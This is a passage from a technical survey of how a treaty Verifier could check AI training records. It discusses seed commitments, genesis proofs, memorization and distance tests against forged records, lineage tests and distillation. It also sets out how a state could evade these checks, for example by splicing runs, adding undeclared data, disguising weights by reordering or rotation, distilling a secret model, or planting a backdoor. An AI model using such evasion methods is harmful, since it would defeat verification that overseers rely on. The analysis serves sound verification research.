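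The argument depends on the rearranged finishes being far apart, which Choi and colleagues do not prove. They give a counterexample, a two-layer network trained on data where the correct answer is always zero. Training drives all its weights to zero, so every rearrangement gives the same point and N is 1. They leave open which conditions would exclude cases like this. The Verifier can still rearrange the units of any finished model and measure the distances directly.

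A more serious problem arises when the forger is a state with a secret model. Under the argument, a run fails if it ends at a rearranged copy of the target, but such a copy behaves exactly like the original. A state that hasn't shown anyone its secret weights could declare whichever copy it reached. The symmetry therefore protects against forgery only if the weights are already on record, for instance because the state has published their hash.

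Hiding a model that nobody has seen is difficult because honest training on harmless data would have to produce the secret model's abilities. If it did, either the data was not harmless or the secret model was used to write some of it. The second case is distillation, which no rule about starting weights can prevent.

### Runs that inherit their start

A treaty that required a seed for every run would forbid a lot of ordinary work. Developers fine-tune existing models, resume runs after a hardware failure and continue training old models on new data. None of these runs has a random start, so the Verifier needs another way to accept their W₀.

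If a run starts from earlier weights, the Verifier can trace them back through Jia and colleagues' chain of trust, which would now end at a seed instead of at weights that merely look random. At each link, the Verifier checks that the hash of W₀ matches a checkpoint from an earlier run whose record passed. For a resumed run, the Verifier also checks that the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data match the earlier record, since a Prover could otherwise alter these between the two records.

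Tracing doesn't work for models whose makers never kept a record. Many such models will already be in circulation when any treaty begins, including some that anyone can download, and nobody can give them a seed after the fact. The parties could agree on a list of older models, identified by hash, that count as acceptable starting points. They would have to close the list early, because a state that could add to it later might pass off its secret model as an old one.

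A closed list also makes false claims of descent riskier. If a state falsely declares that its secret model came from a listed one, the record must include a segment connecting the listed weights to the secret ones, and no honest training run leads from one to the other. The Verifier could also use lineage tests, which look for signs of shared ancestry in the finished weights.

### What a "genesis proof" covers

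*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) contains the most detailed recent proposal about the start of a run. With a zero-knowledge proof, a state could convince the Verifier that a computation is correct without revealing private data such as its model and training data. Before training, the state publishes a single hash that covers its training specification, its dataset and W₀. It must then supply a "genesis proof", as follows.

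1. The Verifier picks random positions in the committed dataset.
2. The state runs one complete training step from W₀, using the examples at those positions.
3. The state proves that the examples belong to the dataset, that the step followed the specification, and that the resulting weights W₁ are the first entry in the training record.

The Verifier picks the positions only after the state has published the hash, so the state cannot prepare the step in advance. The proof therefore ties the declared weights, data and code to a computation that somebody actually carried out.

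Despite the name, it does not establish where the starting weights, W₀, came from. A model the state had pretrained in secret would pass, for the same reason it passes replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave closing it to a future upgrade.

Their list of what the upgrade still needs shows that a seed rule is harder to apply than Choi and colleagues' formula suggests. Both sides must agree on how to turn random bits into weights with the right spread, how to round them, and how to write them to a file. Any difference in rounding would change the hash of W₀, so even an honest state would fail the check.

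The missing origin also weakens the feature that a treaty would most want to use. In the proposal, each later proof carries a running total of the operations spent on training,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t)

and confirms that the total is still below a maximum the state declared at the start. The total counts only from W₀. If a state spent 5 × 10²⁵ operations in secret and another 10²⁴ in the open, the total would end at 10²⁴, comfortably below the 10²⁵ that the EU's AI Act uses as a threshold for extra obligations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues analyse three ways to understate compute (a larger model, more data or more steps than declared), but not training that took place before W₀.

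Nobody can produce a genesis proof for a large model yet. The proof has to cover a whole training step, including the backward pass that calculates the correction to each weight. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has demonstrated such a proof for even a million-weight model in the arithmetic that AI chips use. They call this the riskiest item on their roadmap and estimate that a working prototype of the whole system is about 36 months away.

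SciCheck is a cruder way to judge the start. The Verifier trains a reference model under the same published plan and compares statistics from each batch, such as the prediction error and the size of the weights. A run that began from trained weights would probably stand out, because its error would be low from the beginning. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this case, however, and the trainer reports the statistics, so it could copy them from an honest run. In their experiments, no statistical detector could distinguish fabricated runs with copied statistics from honest ones. Verification also costs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining the model, which would be far too expensive for the runs of most concern under a treaty.

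### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task such as a maths problem, a scorer rates the attempt, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The attempts are the training data. They depend on the model's weights at that moment, so the Prover cannot hash them before training, as the first step of the seed construction requires. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning or to methods that train several models together.

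The protocol has an extension for data that arrives in large batches, where the Prover trains on each batch before seeing the next. The Prover derives a new seed from each batch and uses it to set the order of the examples. The batches must be too large for the Prover to try every order. Ten examples have about 3.6 million possible orders, which a computer could easily list, but a thousand examples have far too many.

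Committing the random start works reasonably well if the training data comes from somewhere else. But in reinforcement learning, the Prover knows the current weights while producing the data, and a forger needs that knowledge to build examples that steer the model. These runs also usually begin from a pretrained model, so the Verifier must trace where those starting weights came from. This gap is becoming more important as reinforcement learning becomes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, increasingly central to the abilities of the most advanced models.

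They suggest that the state commit to the process that generates the data, since it cannot commit to the data itself. The training specification, which stays private apart from its hash, would include the random seed and sampling settings for every attempt. Together with the model's current weights, these fully determine each attempt, so a proof could confirm that the recorded attempt is the right one. Many methods also keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, to keep the new version from drifting too far from it. The state would commit to that copy too, and the pretraining record would show where it came from.

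The scorer must be verifiable too. If it is a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, the specification can include it directly. A scorer that is itself a trained model needs its own training record, including a start that can be verified. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recommend beginning with maths and programming tasks, which a fixed rule can score.

So far this is only an outline, one of 13 open problems in their proposal. It assumes that the state can reproduce each attempt exactly. That seems feasible for a maths problem, but much less so when the model uses a live website or talks to a person, because either may respond differently the second time.

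## Splicing histories and adding data, tested in 2023

A committed seed fixes how a run begins, but a state could still falsify the rest by splicing two runs together or training on extra data that it leaves out of the record. Either can require only one false segment, which a Verifier that replays 20 segments out of 1,000 would probably miss. The Verifier therefore needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, so that it can replay only those that look suspicious.

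Choi and colleagues designed such tests and tried them on forged histories of language models, whereas the earlier forgery experiments had used image classifiers. Most of their forgeries involved the 18-segment GPT-2 run described earlier. They also used three models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. EleutherAI has published Pythia's checkpoints and the exact order of its training data, so an outsider has much of what a Verifier would get from a declared run. All the experiments needed only four Nvidia A40 chips, so these models are far smaller than any a treaty would cover.

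### Measuring memorization

The tests rely on a side effect of training. When a model trains on a passage, its error on that passage falls by more than its error on similar text it hasn't seen. Choi and colleagues define the memorization of an example d by a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = (average of L(d′, W) over validation examples d′) − L(d, W)

where L is the prediction error and the validation examples are the ones that the committed data order keeps out of training. A positive value means that the model predicts d better than it predicts unseen text. Some passages are easy to predict anyway, so the tests mostly use the change in M over one segment, called the memorization delta:

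ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Before a segment begins, its data is like any other unseen text. Updates during the segment adjust the weights to fit that data, and later updates partly undo the adjustment as they fit other data. M is therefore highest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment, then fades gradually. On a chart with one row for each data segment and one column for each checkpoint, the peaks form a diagonal. Choi and colleagues found this diagonal in GPT-2 and Pythia, and also when GPT-2 went through the same data twice in different orders. The diagonal disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a data order that the run had not followed.

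To test for this pattern statistically, the Verifier estimates the median ΔM for the training data as a whole, then counts how many examples from the declared segment are above it. If the model did not train on those examples in that segment, each has an even chance of being above the median. If 65 out of 100 are above it, the declared data probably belongs to that segment, because chance would produce a count that high less than 0.2% of the time. The test does not show the order in which the model used the examples within the segment.

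The effect grows with the size of the model and weakens late in training, when the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) shrinks. In the last checkpoints of the 70-million-weight Pythia model, the values for recent and unseen data largely overlapped, but in the 1-billion-weight model the diagonal was still clear at the end.

### A splice after the ninth checkpoint

Choi and colleagues simulated a splice by reporting the checkpoints of one GPT-2 run up to the ninth and those of another run after that. They assumed that both runs followed a committed data order, so the declared data matched the checkpoints on either side of the join. In a real forgery, the second run could have trained on anything before the join without any of it appearing in the record.

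The distance between neighbouring checkpoints jumped at the join, as it had when Jia and colleagues spliced image classifiers. A Verifier can calculate this distance from the checkpoint files without running the model and can then replay the segment to confirm the forgery.

In an honest run, a checkpoint still predicts data from several segments back slightly better than unseen text, because it has partly memorized that data. After the splice, this advantage disappeared abruptly for all data the record placed before it, because the later checkpoints had a different training history. The Verifier has to test data from several segments back to detect this. The first checkpoint after the splice may well have memorized its own most recent data, so it could pass a test on that data alone.

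A state could try to avoid the cut-off by training the second run on the first run's data as well. The secret training would then need more compute, and the jump in the weights would remain, because separate runs end up with different weights.

### Interpolated checkpoints

A forger can hide the jump by filling the gap with invented checkpoints. Each is a weighted average of the real checkpoints at either end,

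W = a·W_B + (1 − a)·W_A

with a rising from 0 to 1 along the way. The weights then appear to move in small steps. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 honestly up to the fifth checkpoint and averaged their way to the final one. By choosing the values of a carefully, they made the error on validation data follow the honest curve exactly.

However, averaging two checkpoints does not train the model on anything. The invented checkpoints showed no special memorization of the data the record assigned to them, so the diagonal stopped where they began. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to detect this. In the preprint, Choi and colleagues report the same result for their largest Pythia model, with invented checkpoints between the 67th and the 80th.

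Interpolation also makes random replay more effective, because it replaces one false segment with many. Pythia's record has 143 segments. If a Verifier replayed 20 of them, it would have a 14% chance of finding a single false segment, but an 87% chance of finding at least one of 13.

In a footnote that appears in the preprint but not in the published paper, Choi and colleagues consider a forger who restores the missing memorization by training each invented checkpoint on its declared data. They expected this to move the weights a long way, which might show up in the distances between checkpoints, but they report no test of it. This gap matters because a state could easily pay for the extra training.

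### Skipped data

A Prover can also declare data that it never used. A company might do this to claim safety training that it skipped, but a state is more likely to do it to hide training on secret data. If the state replaces a tenth of a segment's declared data with secret data, it still trains on the declared number of examples, and the weights move about as far as expected.

The test for skipped data starts from the unseen validation examples. The Verifier finds the value of ΔM that separates the lowest 10% of them from the rest. Examples that the model has just trained on rarely fall below this line, but skipped examples behave like unseen text, so about 10% of them do. More generally, let p be the chosen percentage, κ the fraction of the segment that the Prover skipped, and F₀ the share of examples that would fall below the line if the Prover had skipped nothing. The share that actually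 falls below it is about

F = (1 − κ)·F₀ + κ·p

The first term cannot be negative, so F is at least κ·p. Dividing by p gives

λ = F / p ≥ κ

and λ is therefore an upper estimate of how much the Prover skipped. Suppose p is 10% and F₀ is 1%. An honest segment gives λ = 0.1. If the Prover skipped half the data, F would be 5.5% and λ would be 0.55.

Choi and colleagues skipped 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a GPT-2 run and calculated λ from 1% of the data, with 20 random seeds. The estimate was low for honest segments and consistently distinguished them from segments with even small omissions. The Verifier can use high values to choose which segments to replay, but a high value doesn't prove that the Prover skipped anything, since λ is only an upper limit.

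The estimate was tight for GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models, but not for the smallest Pythia model. For the largest model, Choi and colleagues found that the estimate was only about 0.05 for honest segments of 5,000 steps, so the test would still work if a Prover saved checkpoints less often. The derivation assumes that the skipped examples are a random sample of the segment, so it does not cover a state that chooses them deliberately.

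### Undeclared data

The most worrying forgery for a treaty is one where the state trains on everything it declared and then on extra data. Choi and colleagues added data to one GPT-2 segment at a time, either the first, tenth or last. They added either 50% more web text (roughly 245 million tokens) or 5% more data as code from GitHub (roughly 25 million tokens).

The memorization test found nothing unusual, even with 50% more data, because it checks whether the model trained on the declared examples, and the model had. The Verifier cannot measure how well a model has memorized text that the Verifier doesn't have.

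Training on the added data moved the weights further, so the altered segment stood out on a chart of distances between checkpoints. When Choi and colleagues replayed the segment with only the declared data, the result also differed from the reported checkpoint by more than the usual noise between honest replays.

Smaller additions are harder to find. In the preprint, Choi and colleagues added 1/32 (about 3%) more data to one segment of the smallest Pythia model's training run. Replay could still detect the addition, but they report a suspicious rise in distance only for the middle segment, not the first or last, so the Verifier would have no particular reason to replay those two. The published paper is more cautious and claims a larger movement of the weights only when the extra data is significant in amount or different in kind.

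To recognize an unusual distance, the Verifier has to know how far the weights should have moved. It can replay a few random segments and estimate the others from those. If a state added data to every segment, all the distances would rise and none would stand out, but any segment the Verifier replayed would then be a false one. The tests work worst when a state adds a modest amount of data to a few segments, because the Verifier probably won't pick those segments at random and the change in distance may be too small to notice.

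A small share of a segment can be a lot of data. Suppose a treaty-sized run uses 10 trillion tokens in 1,000 segments. If a 1% addition to one segment went unnoticed, the state would have trained on 100 million undeclared tokens, or tens of millions of words. That amount is negligible under a treaty that limits total compute, but it could be very important under one that forbids training on weapons data.

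### The combined protocol and its cost

| Forgery | Distance between checkpoints | Memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Splice | Jumps at the join | Memorization of earlier data stops at the join |
| Interpolated checkpoints | No single large jump | No peak for the latest declared data |
| Skipped data | Can look normal if other data replaces it | λ rises |
| Undeclared data | Rises if the addition is large or of a different kind | No sign |

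Replay should expose all four if the Verifier picks the right segment, though Choi and colleagues demonstrated this only for undeclared data. They combine the tests into one protocol:

1. The Verifier checks that the transcript ends in the declared final weights and that the seed generates the declared starting weights.
2. For every segment, it samples about 1% of the declared data and checks for the expected memorization and a low λ. It also checks that the validation error changes smoothly and that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.
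3. It makes a list of the segments that fail, and adds some random ones.
4. It replays every segment on the list. If a result is too far from the reported checkpoint, it can replay that segment several times to rule out noise.

The sampling in the second step requires about four measurements of prediction error for every hundred training examples. Each measurement takes about a third as much computation as training on the same example, so the sampling takes 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the original training compute.

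This figure does not include replay. Replaying one of GPT-2's 18 segments would add 5.6%, while replaying 20 segments out of 1,000 would add 2%. The figure also leaves out the longer look back that revealed the cut-off at the splice. Choi and colleagues treat that step as optional because it requires testing the same data on more checkpoints. The basic protocol therefore relies mainly on the jump in the weights to find a splice.

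Choi and colleagues leave open how unusual a distance must be before the Verifier replays the segment, and how many random segments it should add.

A state might also train on chips of its own design that the Verifier cannot obtain. For this case, Choi and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the Prover replay the chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints more often. The Verifier would test those checkpoints in the same way and repeat the process until the pieces were small enough for it to replay. Choi and colleagues did not develop the idea further.

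They also compare the protocol to inspections under New START, an arms treaty between the United States and Russia, in which each state lets its rival inspect nuclear launchers it has already disclosed. The protocol gives the Verifier no way to discover a model that the state has kept secret, so it is not comparable to the IAEA's monitoring of uranium enrichment.

### What gets past the tests

Choi and colleagues say their methods defeat every published attack on Proof-of-Learning, but they don't claim to have proved the methods secure against new attacks. They list several forgeries that could escape detection, and each would benefit a state in a different way.

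Adding a small amount of data could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a rare input. Small direct edits to the weights could do the same without any training, and a replay might not detect them if they were smaller than its tolerance. A state could use a backdoor to hide an ability during inspection, or to keep secret control over a model that others use. Neither method needs a large budget. But small edits probably could not transfer a secret model's general abilities into the declared one.

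A Prover could also use a lower learning rate than it reports. The weights would then move less at each step, which could hide the extra distance caused by undeclared data. Choi and colleagues do not know whether this would make the training worse, but a state could have the resources to find out by trial and error. A replay at the declared learning rate should still give a different result.

A large budget seems most useful for combining forgeries. Each test targets a particular kind of forgery, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a combination might defeat tests that would catch each part on its own. The tests are also public and take little compute, so a state could run them on its forged record and revise it until it passed before submitting it. A company trying to save money on training would have little reason to do this. The state could not rehearse the random replays this way,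 because it doesn't know which segments the Verifier will draw. It also could not rehearse the secret tests that Shavit proposed.

Baker and colleagues describe memorization tests and random data order as "powerful defenses", but point out that this research considers only dishonest data, starting weights and checkpoints. A Prover could also submit dishonest training code. In their hypothetical example, the code pulls the model towards a chosen target model while appearing to train it normally. They think memorization tests might catch this, but the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments did not include such an attack.

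### Evidence from larger models, 2025 and 2026

More recent work supports the idea that models best fit the data they saw most recently, and extends it to larger models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied models with 1 to 12 billion weights from Pythia and OLMo, another public family. It tested whether each model predicted training examples better the later they appeared in training. The results for individual examples were noisy, but the trend was clear over many of them. The trend also persisted after further training. In all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned versions tested, a correlation that strong would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million times. A model's predictions showed almost no correlation with the data order of an independently trained model of the same size.

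That is good evidence that the effect persists as models grow, at least up to 12 billion weights. But Kuditipudi and colleagues wanted to trace which model another was derived from, and they worked with honest training records. A state that forges a record may try to produce the expected pattern.

Memorization also fades more unevenly than the average curves suggest. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion weights could or could not reproduce word for word, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. Among the passages a model could reproduce, updates from other data constantly weakened its memory of those that appeared more than five times in the training data, so the model needed the repetition to keep them. Other updates had little effect on the rarer passages, which lasted without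 repetition. They used only 128 passages for each model and simulated one update at each available checkpoint instead of tracing the passages through the real training run. Exact reproduction is also a much stricter standard than the small drop in error that the Verifier measures. Still, the results suggest that a Verifier looking for a splice should average over many examples, since a few passages could persist or fade for reasons unrelated to forgery.

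None of this work repeats the splice or the interpolation on a larger model. Liu and Sharma came closest when they used the 2023 statistical test as a baseline for their own scheme, which they ran on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. The older test could not reliably detect added data, as Choi and colleagues had also found. Liu and Sharma's scheme replays about 1% of individual training steps, chosen at random. It detected added, skipped and substituted data almost every time, at levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. However, they spread the false data evenly through the run, so random replay had many chances to find it. It would have far fewer chances if a state put all its secret data into a few steps.

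## Finding a hidden ancestor in the finished weights, 2025 to 2026

The checks described so far test a training record that the inspected state wrote itself. The finished model provides separate evidence. If a state continues training from a secret model, the final weights will usually still resemble the secret ones. Lineage tests look for this resemblance and need no transcript, so they give the Verifier a second way to catch a hidden starting checkpoint if the state gets past the seed check.

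Researchers built most of these tests to settle who had copied whose model. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, held nearly three million in July 2026. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% have no parent model listed, and that nobody checks the parents listed for the rest.

### Testing for separate random starts

In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (February 2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues asked whether two models began from separate random weights. They call models that did so independent, even if the models trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

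The obvious approach is to measure how similar the two sets of weights are, but it is hard to know how much similarity is suspicious. Zhu and colleagues solve this with the symmetry behind Choi and colleagues' argument about seeds, which is that ordinary training favours no order of the hidden units over another. To compare models A and B, the tester

1. measures the similarity between A's weights and B's;
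2. shuffles A's hidden units at random and measures again, T times in all;
3. counts the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to B as A itself is. If there are c of them, the p-value is

   p = (1 + c) / (T + 1)

If the models had separate starts, the real order of A's units is no more likely to match B than a shuffled one, so p will be 0.01 or less only about 1% of the time. If B descends from A, its units are still in A's order, and shuffling ruins the match. The 1% false-alarm rate depends on how A was trained but requires no assumptions about B, so a Verifier that knows how A was trained doesn't have to trust the state's account of B.

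With 99 shuffles, p cannot go below 0.01. A faster version pairs each hidden unit in A with the most similar one in B, then checks whether the matched units appear in the same order in both models. It does this for each layer and combines the results, which allows much smaller p-values.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama-7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. The faster test gave all 69 a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. The p-values for unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.01 would falsely flag one or two of the 141 unrelated pairs. A Verifier could lower the threshold to one in a billion and still catch all 69 related pairs.

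Even long further training did not hide the relationship. Llemma had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. In the earlier example of a hidden start, the declared training added only 11% to the secret training. The Verifier should therefore find that connection easily with this test, if it has the secret model to compare.

Similar training did not cause false alarms either. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the data order. They ran four tests at each of four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests.

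### Comparing what the models say

Some tests need only the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, February 2025) describes one in which the tester sends the same random prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, then counts how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models often agree too, so the tester also compares the suspect with control models known not to be its parent. The tester reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control.

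They evaluated the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true relationships (its recall). Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to pick up unrelated models that happened to behave alike. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on one collection of models and below 10% on a more varied one.

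A test that is wrong in one of every ten or twenty accusations is a poor basis for accusing a state of breaking a treaty, though it may be tolerable for a company deciding which models to investigate. Nikolić and colleagues got precision close to 100%, however, when they tested one suspected parent instead of searching a list.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, choose their prompts more carefully, searching for ones on which the base model gives one randomly chosen token a slightly higher probability than another. Its descendants tend to rank the two tokens the same way, while an unrelated model would do so only by chance. In tests on five base models and 693 fine-tuned or compressed versions, the method found most of the descendants with almost no false alarms. The few it missed had typically lost much of their general ability.

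Behaviour is still a less reliable guide to ancestry than weights. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but Zhu and colleagues found that its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the predictions of two independently trained models did. A Verifier that can examine the declared weights in a trusted cluster would need behavioural tests mainly for models that a state offers to the public without declaring them.

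### The residual-signature test

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, published a weight-based test in August 2026 that requires neither prompts nor training data. It uses the fact that a language model consists of a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. Within a block, one weight matrix (W_in) feeds the hidden units and another (W_out) combines their results. The test multiplies the two:

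M = W_out · W_in

Training gives this product an unusually strong component along the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Unrelated models share this component, so the test subtracts it:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) · I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries and d is its number of rows. The remainder, R, is specific to the model and its relatives. The lineage score is the average similarity of R across matching blocks. It is close to 1 for near relatives and 0 for unrelated models.

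Thakur and Khoury tested the score on small GPT-2-style models with about 30 million weights, using 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs. The descendants had been trained further, rounded to lower precision, or pruned (some of their weights were set to zero). The lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, for a model with 70% of its weights pruned, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.004. The test also separated 52 pairs of simpler networks perfectly.

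The much simpler method of comparing the weights directly did too. Three older methods that run the models on sample inputs did less well overall. On the GPT-2-style models, their AUROC scores were 0.99, 0.91 and 0.86, where 1 means every related pair scored above every unrelated pair and 0.5 is no better than chance.

On public models, two close descendants of Llama 2 scored above 0.99 and Code Llama scored 0.336, while none of seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. The formal guarantee is weak despite this wide gap. The test flags a model that scores higher than every unrelated model available for comparison. With n such models, it guarantees only that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1), or one in eight here. A state that designs its own architecture may leave the Verifier with no unrelated models of the right shape. The shuffling test avoids this problem because it makes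 its own comparisons.

### What disguises do to each test

A state could disguise its secret model before declaring it as a starting point. Some disguises change the weights without changing the model's output, so they require no training and do not reduce its performance.

The simplest way to disguise a model's ancestry is to reorder its hidden units. When Thakur and Khoury did this to descendants of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, direct comparison of the weights lost more than 93% of its signal. Their own score changed by less than one part in ten million, because it multiplies two weight matrices together, which cancels out both reordering and rescaling of the hidden units. In the experiment closest to a hidden start, they reordered and rescaled small networks and then trained them further, and the score still separated related from unrelated models perfectly.

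The shuffling test relies on the order of the units, so it fails if the state reorders them. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test, which they call robust. In Llama-type models, each hidden unit computes two numbers from separate sets of weights and multiplies them, so anyone who moves a unit to disguise the model has to move both sets. The robust test pairs up the units of the two models using the first set of numbers, pairs them again using the second, and checks whether the pairings agree. In unrelated models they agree only by chance. This test has no formal guarantee, but its results for the 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread almost as evenly as true p-values would be.

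The robust test also worked after rotation, a disguise that mixes the numbers passing between blocks and adjusts the surrounding weights to compensate. When Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 with a rotated copy of itself, the faster order-based tests gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.32, as if the two models were unrelated. The robust test still gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. They also replaced the 32 feed-forward layers of a Llama 2 descendant one at a time, each with a new layer trained from scratch to imitate the original. The robust test still gave p-values of about 10⁻²⁶ or lower when applied to the replaced layer alone.

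The residual-signature test would probably fail against a rotation that Zhu and colleagues had already published, though Thakur and Khoury did not try this. They acknowledge that a rotation would destroy their signal, but argue that it would also change the output of models like Llama, because their blocks contain learned scaling factors. Zhu and colleagues' rotation leaves the output intact by changing those factors too.

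| Test | Reordered hidden units | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of weights | Loses most of its signal | Should fail |
| Shuffling test | Fails | Fails |
| Robust test (two pairings) | Works | Works |
| Residual signature | Works | Should fail |
| Agreement on prompts | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Prompt-based tests are unaffected because the model's output stays the same. To defeat them, a state would have to change how the model behaves. Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against anyone trying to do that.

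A state could also alter the weights to lower a lineage score, though this would make the model somewhat worse. Thakur and Khoury found that, in small networks, lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model raised the error by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below that level raised the error by 12%. A state might well accept either increase. It could also declare further training afterwards to repair the damage, although that might also raise the score again.

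Using several tests together makes evasion harder, and an attempt to disguise a model can itself be evidence of concealment. Bin Adil and Aamir treat it as a warning sign when two models look different in a direct comparison but similar on measures that ignore reordering or rotation. Ordinary training does not shuffle a model's units, so a state would have trouble explaining that result.

### A secret ancestor and a distilled student

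A lineage test compares two models, and the main obstacle for a treaty is that a state would withhold the secret one. Bin Adil and Aamir maintain a library of 37 base models. They took 15 public models with documented parentage and compared each with eight possible parents from the library. Their tool identified all 13 true parents and falsely matched none of the other 107 pairs. But it could find those parents only because they were in the library. A model derived from a secret ancestor would produce "no match", as would an honest model trained from scratch.

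The behavioural tests also require access to the suspected parent. Hu and colleagues need its weights to construct their prompts, and the test that Kuditipudi and colleagues ran on Pythia and OLMo requires the order of the parent's training data. A clean result therefore rules out only the ancestors that the Verifier thought to check and could obtain.

Distillation gets around weight-based tests because the student inherits none of the teacher's weights. Thakur and Khoury trained students to imitate their GPT-2-style models. The students agreed with their teachers slightly more often than independently trained models did, but their average lineage score was 0.002, which is the correct result for a test of inherited weights. A state with the resources to distil its secret model can therefore evade these tests, so the Verifier has to look for traces in the training data or the student's behaviour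 instead.

### Public, stolen and leaked ancestors

The tests are most useful against a state that saves compute by starting from somebody else's model. The Verifier can keep copies of public models, and the owner of a stolen model has a strong reason to supply a copy for comparison inside the trusted cluster. Checking many possible ancestors takes little effort, since Bin Adil and Aamir's test needs to read only 100–300 MB of a roughly 15 GB model.

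Averaging several parent models into one does not necessarily hide which parents were used. For one public mixture, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered each parent's share to within 0.011 of the published figure. This method, too, works only if the parents are available for comparison.

The same tests can be used to check a state's claim that its model descends from one on the treaty's list of approved older models. If the robust test finds no relationship, the claim is probably false, because descendants normally remain easy to recognize even after long training.

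Parties to a treaty should agree on the tests and thresholds before a dispute arises. In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had been derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It cited a correlation of 0.927 between the two models in how the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer. Huawei denied the claim. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the figure for unrelated models, which is roughly 0.3 to 0.7. They add that no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

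If a checkpoint leaked from a secret programme, the Verifier could test whether each of the state's declared models was related to it. Zhu and colleagues used their test to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

These tests do not show which model came first, so a match would not prove that the declared model had a hidden ancestor. Anyone with a copy of the declared model could fine-tune it and present the result as its leaked ancestor, and a state caught by a genuine leak would surely claim that someone had. The accuser would need other evidence that the leaked model existed before the declared run began, such as a hash of its file with a reliable date.

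### Two declared models with the same secret parent

A state that has spent heavily on a secret model will probably want to use it more than once. Suppose it declares two models, each with its own seed, but trained both from the same secret checkpoint. The Verifier can compare the two models without seeing that checkpoint. If both records were true, the models' weights would be independent, so a very low p-value in a test of independence indicates that at least one record is false.

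The tests cannot distinguish a parent and child from two models with a common ancestor, which Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation. That does not matter here, because either relationship contradicts the record. The tests also reliably detect pairs that share only a common ancestor. The 21 Llama-type models belong to six families, each with one base model, so only 15 of the 69 related pairs can be a parent and its direct child. The other 54 are siblings or more distant relatives, and the tests detected all of them.

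The Verifier could run this comparison on every pair of a state's declared models, using the robust test in case the state has disguised one of them. The comparison would also expose a long run reported as several short ones, the cheat Shavit described, if the state claimed that each run started from scratch. A match would not show what the secret parent was trained on or how much compute it used, but the state would have to explain it. To avoid a match, the state would have to derive only one declared model from each secret parent, or spend compute distilling the others.

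A similar comparison might help detect splicing. The first and last checkpoints in an honest record come from the same random start, which may not be true of a spliced record. The Verifier could compare them without knowing where the join is. Bin Adil and Aamir cite SeedPrints, a method that detects traces of the starting seed in a trained model, which suggests that some evidence of a shared start survives training. It is uncertain whether that evidence would remain clear after a full-scale run, and a state could defeat the comparison by giving both runs the same start.

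## Training on the output of a secret model, 2025 to 2026

A state can distil a secret model instead of building on its weights, using it as a teacher that writes training text for a declared student model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, says Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition. She adds that AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google's Gemini Flash models, for instance, learn from larger Gemini models and cost less to run.

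To hide dangerous training this way, a state would train the teacher in secret, either with more compute than the treaty allows or on data the treaty forbids. It would declare only the student's run.

### Why the declared run passes

The seed check depends on what the training text contains, not on who wrote it. Having the Verifier supply the number that goes into the seed makes no difference, because any random start will do.

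Replay passes too, however precise it is, because the state really carries out every declared step.

The training text and validation text used in the memorization tests contain about the same share of the teacher's writing, so comparing them is fair. The student memorizes each batch at the point in training given in the record, and its weights move a normal distance because no undeclared data went into the run.

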